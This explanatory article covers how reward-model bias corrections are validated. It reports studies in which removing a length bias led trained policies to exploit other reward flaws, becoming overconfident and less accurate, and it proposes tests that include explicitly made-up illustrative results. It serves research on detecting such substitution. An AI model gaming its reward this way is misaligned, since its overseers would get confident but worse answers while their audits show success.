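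Agreement with people is closer to a test of validity, but the result depends on the statistic used. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.511. For all 21 judges, the two figures were 34 to 41 points apart. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, graders would agree a third of the time by chance, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Comparisons of a judge before and after a remedy should use the same statistic throughout and include ties.

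The choice of benchmark matters even more. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least one benchmark of each kind, using both answer orders and at least three runs.

### Removed, or only moved?

Suppose a developer has corrected a reward model's preference for long answers. Developers usually check such a correction with audit data, a fixed set of answers that the reward model scores before and after the change. If the scores no longer rise with length, they consider the correction successful. But a policy trained on the corrected reward writes answers that are not in the audit data, and it may learn to exploit another flaw in the reward.

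Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no test on audit data alone can rule this out in general. Their argument rests on an example simple enough to work through by hand. Describe each answer by its length, its confidence and its quality, measured in standard deviations from the average. Only quality should count, but the reward model adds up all three:

reward = length + confidence + quality

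The remedy subtracts length from the reward and leaves confidence plus quality. Because the three features are unrelated in the audit data, the corrected reward has no correlation with length. Its correlation with quality also rises from 0.58 to 0.71, so the remedy is a clear success on paper.

What happens in training depends on how the features go together in the policy's own answers. If they follow a normal distribution, the policy that maximises the usual objective (average reward minus β times drift) shifts the average of each feature by

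shift = sum of the feature's correlations with the rewarded features / β

where a feature's correlation with itself is 1. Take β = 1 and a policy whose longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and better (+0.5), with confidence and quality unrelated. Under the original reward, training raises confidence by −0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5 and quality by 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. Under the corrected reward, it raises each by 1. The remedy has made the policy more confident and its answers worse, although the reward for length is gone.

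Other starting policies give other outcomes, with the same two rewards and the same audit data:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Remedy's effect on confidence | Remedy's effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful remedy |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another bias has grown |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias has moved and answers are worse |
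| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations computed on the audit data are identical in all four rows. Knowing the true quality of every audited answer wouldn't help tell the rows apart either, since the audited answers are the same in each.

The proof shows that an audit can mislead, but doesn't establish how often this happens. It treats each conversation as a single question and answer, and assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training doesn't. It also assumes that rewards and features stay within finite limits on the answers the starting policy can produce, that no feature duplicates another, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this last assumption doesn't fit language perfectly, since a very short answer can't contain fifty exclamation marks.

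The example also works only if the audit data differ from the policy's own answers. A developer who audits answers from the starting policy and knows β can estimate what training will do by reweighting those answers by their rewards. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

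Lamparth and colleagues also trained real policies. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. They did four training runs with no penalty, four with a medium penalty and four with a strong one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
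| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the remedy had worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

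How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy dropped its hedges to save words and that reward models give higher scores to the resulting confidence. Fein and colleagues' results on hedging make this plausible. But confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and a policy trained to be brief might also leave out working it needs to reach the right answer. In that case, much of the damage would be overcorrection. The remedy failed under either explanation, but the two problems need different repairs.

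One can learn more by applying the correction at partial strength. If a weaker version improves the answers and the full version harms them, the correction was too strong. If the answers get worse at every strength, the feature probably carried useful information, and adjusting the strength won't make removing it harmless.

Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, but a length penalty could favour flattery in some settings. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the question.

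### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections for length. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve to a reward model's scores by length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But those correlations pool answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models all scored longer answers lower after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

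The other correction, which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had published themselves, removes a direction from the reward model's activations. It still improved results for four of the five reward models.

They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Five show answers getting worse in at least one setting, counting the two retests. Twelve others measure a policy's answers and report an improvement, but don't report whether other irrelevant features changed. The remaining 13 don't measure the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measures the policy's confidence. Because of these gaps, nobody can tell which remedies moved a bias elsewhere, but the gaps don't show that the remedies failed.

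Lamparth and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, to tell whether a remedy has worked, it is enough to compare policies trained with and without it, measuring the true quality of their answers and every irrelevant feature. This is close to true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes in the table above. They are hard to make in practice because true quality is often what the reward model was supposed to estimate, and a list of irrelevant features is never complete. The theorem is most useful where a program or an answer key can check the answers.

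They recommend that a developer run the corrected reward through a short training run, or use it to pick the best of many answers, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The test should use at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with the other.

The developer should also report whether the correction changed the overall scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change any rankings, so ranking tests can't detect it, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. In the earlier example, training would then multiply the odds of a cheerful opening by about 400 instead of about 20.

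### Does a higher benchmark rank mean less bias?

Developers often choose a reward model by its position on a public ranking. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared RewardBench scores with social biases in 24 models. Higher-ranked models tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37. With only 24 models that could be chance, but it gives no sign that higher-ranked models are less biased about gender.

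An average can hide biases that run in opposite directions. Leading models preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype for race and religion, but the stereotyped one for gender and profession, so their overall bias scores were near zero. A single score for "wording bias" could also come out near zero if a reward model penalised hedges and rewarded jargon.

In the same study, INF-ORM-70B, the highest-ranked of the five models that the researchers examined closely, chose the morally acceptable action in only 39.4% of carefully matched pairs, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers changed the prompt to state the task, it chose correctly in 99.6%. A developer who used different prompts before and after applying a remedy could therefore mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of the remedy.

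### Searching for biases nobody has listed

A list of features to track covers only the biases that somebody has thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for others. A large language model takes many pairs of answers and rewrites the worse one in each pair to include a known bias, such as extra length. The judge under test compares the answers, explains its choices, and then explains its mistakes in more depth. The large model reads these explanations and proposes new biases that might have caused the mistakes.

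To test a proposed bias, the large model rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench to match it. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias is added to the list and the search starts again. Starting from seven known biases, the method accepted between 14 and 48 new ones for each of seven small judges. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text exactly. On average, the rewrites raised the error rate by 6.9 points.

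The number of biases is probably too high, because even a tiny increase in errors counts as a bias. A rewrite with no real effect would raise the error rate about half the time by chance. The average increase is harder to dismiss, and Lai and colleagues report checks showing that neither added length nor changed answers explain it. They did not run the search on commercial judges because of the cost. They did use the method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which four of five strong models did no better than guessing.

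A search for biases is most useful for testing a remedy when it is run before and after the remedy is applied, with the same threshold and a control for chance. A bias that appears only in the second search may have replaced the old one. Running the search on answers from the trained policy would be even better, because a replacement bias should show up there.

### A test for one feature: hedging

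A remedy for a reward model that penalises hedges is meant to produce the order that Fein and colleagues proposed, in which a hedge slightly lowers the reward for a correct answer and slightly raises it for a wrong one.

The developer could start with about 500 factual questions and write four versions of the answer to each: correct and plain, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and plain. Versions with a strengthener would again serve as a control for length. It is best to write all of these before seeing which ones the reward model gets wrong. If the remedy needs examples of hedges, the test should use different ones, because a correction that works only for "I'm not sure, but" would still leave other hedges penalized.

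Next, graders with an answer key should mark each version as correct or wrong, to confirm that the hedge doesn't make careful readers reject a right answer. EMBER collected 300 such verdicts per version, which leaves a margin of error of about five points on the difference between two versions. About 1,000 verdicts per version would reduce it to three. Other people, without the key, should say which version they would rather receive. Nobody seems to have checked whether users agree with the proposed order. If they don't, the target needs to be corrected before anyone changes the reward model.

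The reward model then scores every version, with and without the remedy. The main result is the share of questions for which all four versions come out in the right order. The full order matters because adding a bonus to every hedge would correctly lift hedged correct answers above plain wrong ones, but could also lift them above plain correct ones. An LLM judge that grades only correctness just has to accept both correct versions and reject both wrong ones, and do so again on repeat runs.

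A remedy that passes the earlier tests is worth trying in training. The developer first uses each reward to pick the best of 64 answers, which takes less compute than training. The developer then trains policies with the original reward, the corrected reward and the correction at half strength, using two different starting models and four runs of each combination. Using small models keeps the compute for these 24 runs manageable.

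Finally, the trained policies answer new questions that have an answer key, so that no language model's taste affects the accuracy figures. These made-up results show what to look for:

| Reward used in training | Hedges when right | Hedges when wrong | Accuracy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 3% | 60% | 150 |
| With remedy A | 10% | 45% | 60% | 150 |
| With remedy B | 70% | 72% | 60% | 150 |
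| With remedy C | 10% | 45% | 52% | 230 |

Only remedy A has worked. With remedy B, the policy hedges nearly as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Remedy C has produced the right pattern of hedging, but the answers have become longer and less accurate. All three could have passed the test on the four written versions.

The developer should also measure stated confidence, tone and agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and decide beforehand how large a change counts as a failure. With 12 unrelated features, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will cross the usual 5% threshold by luck.
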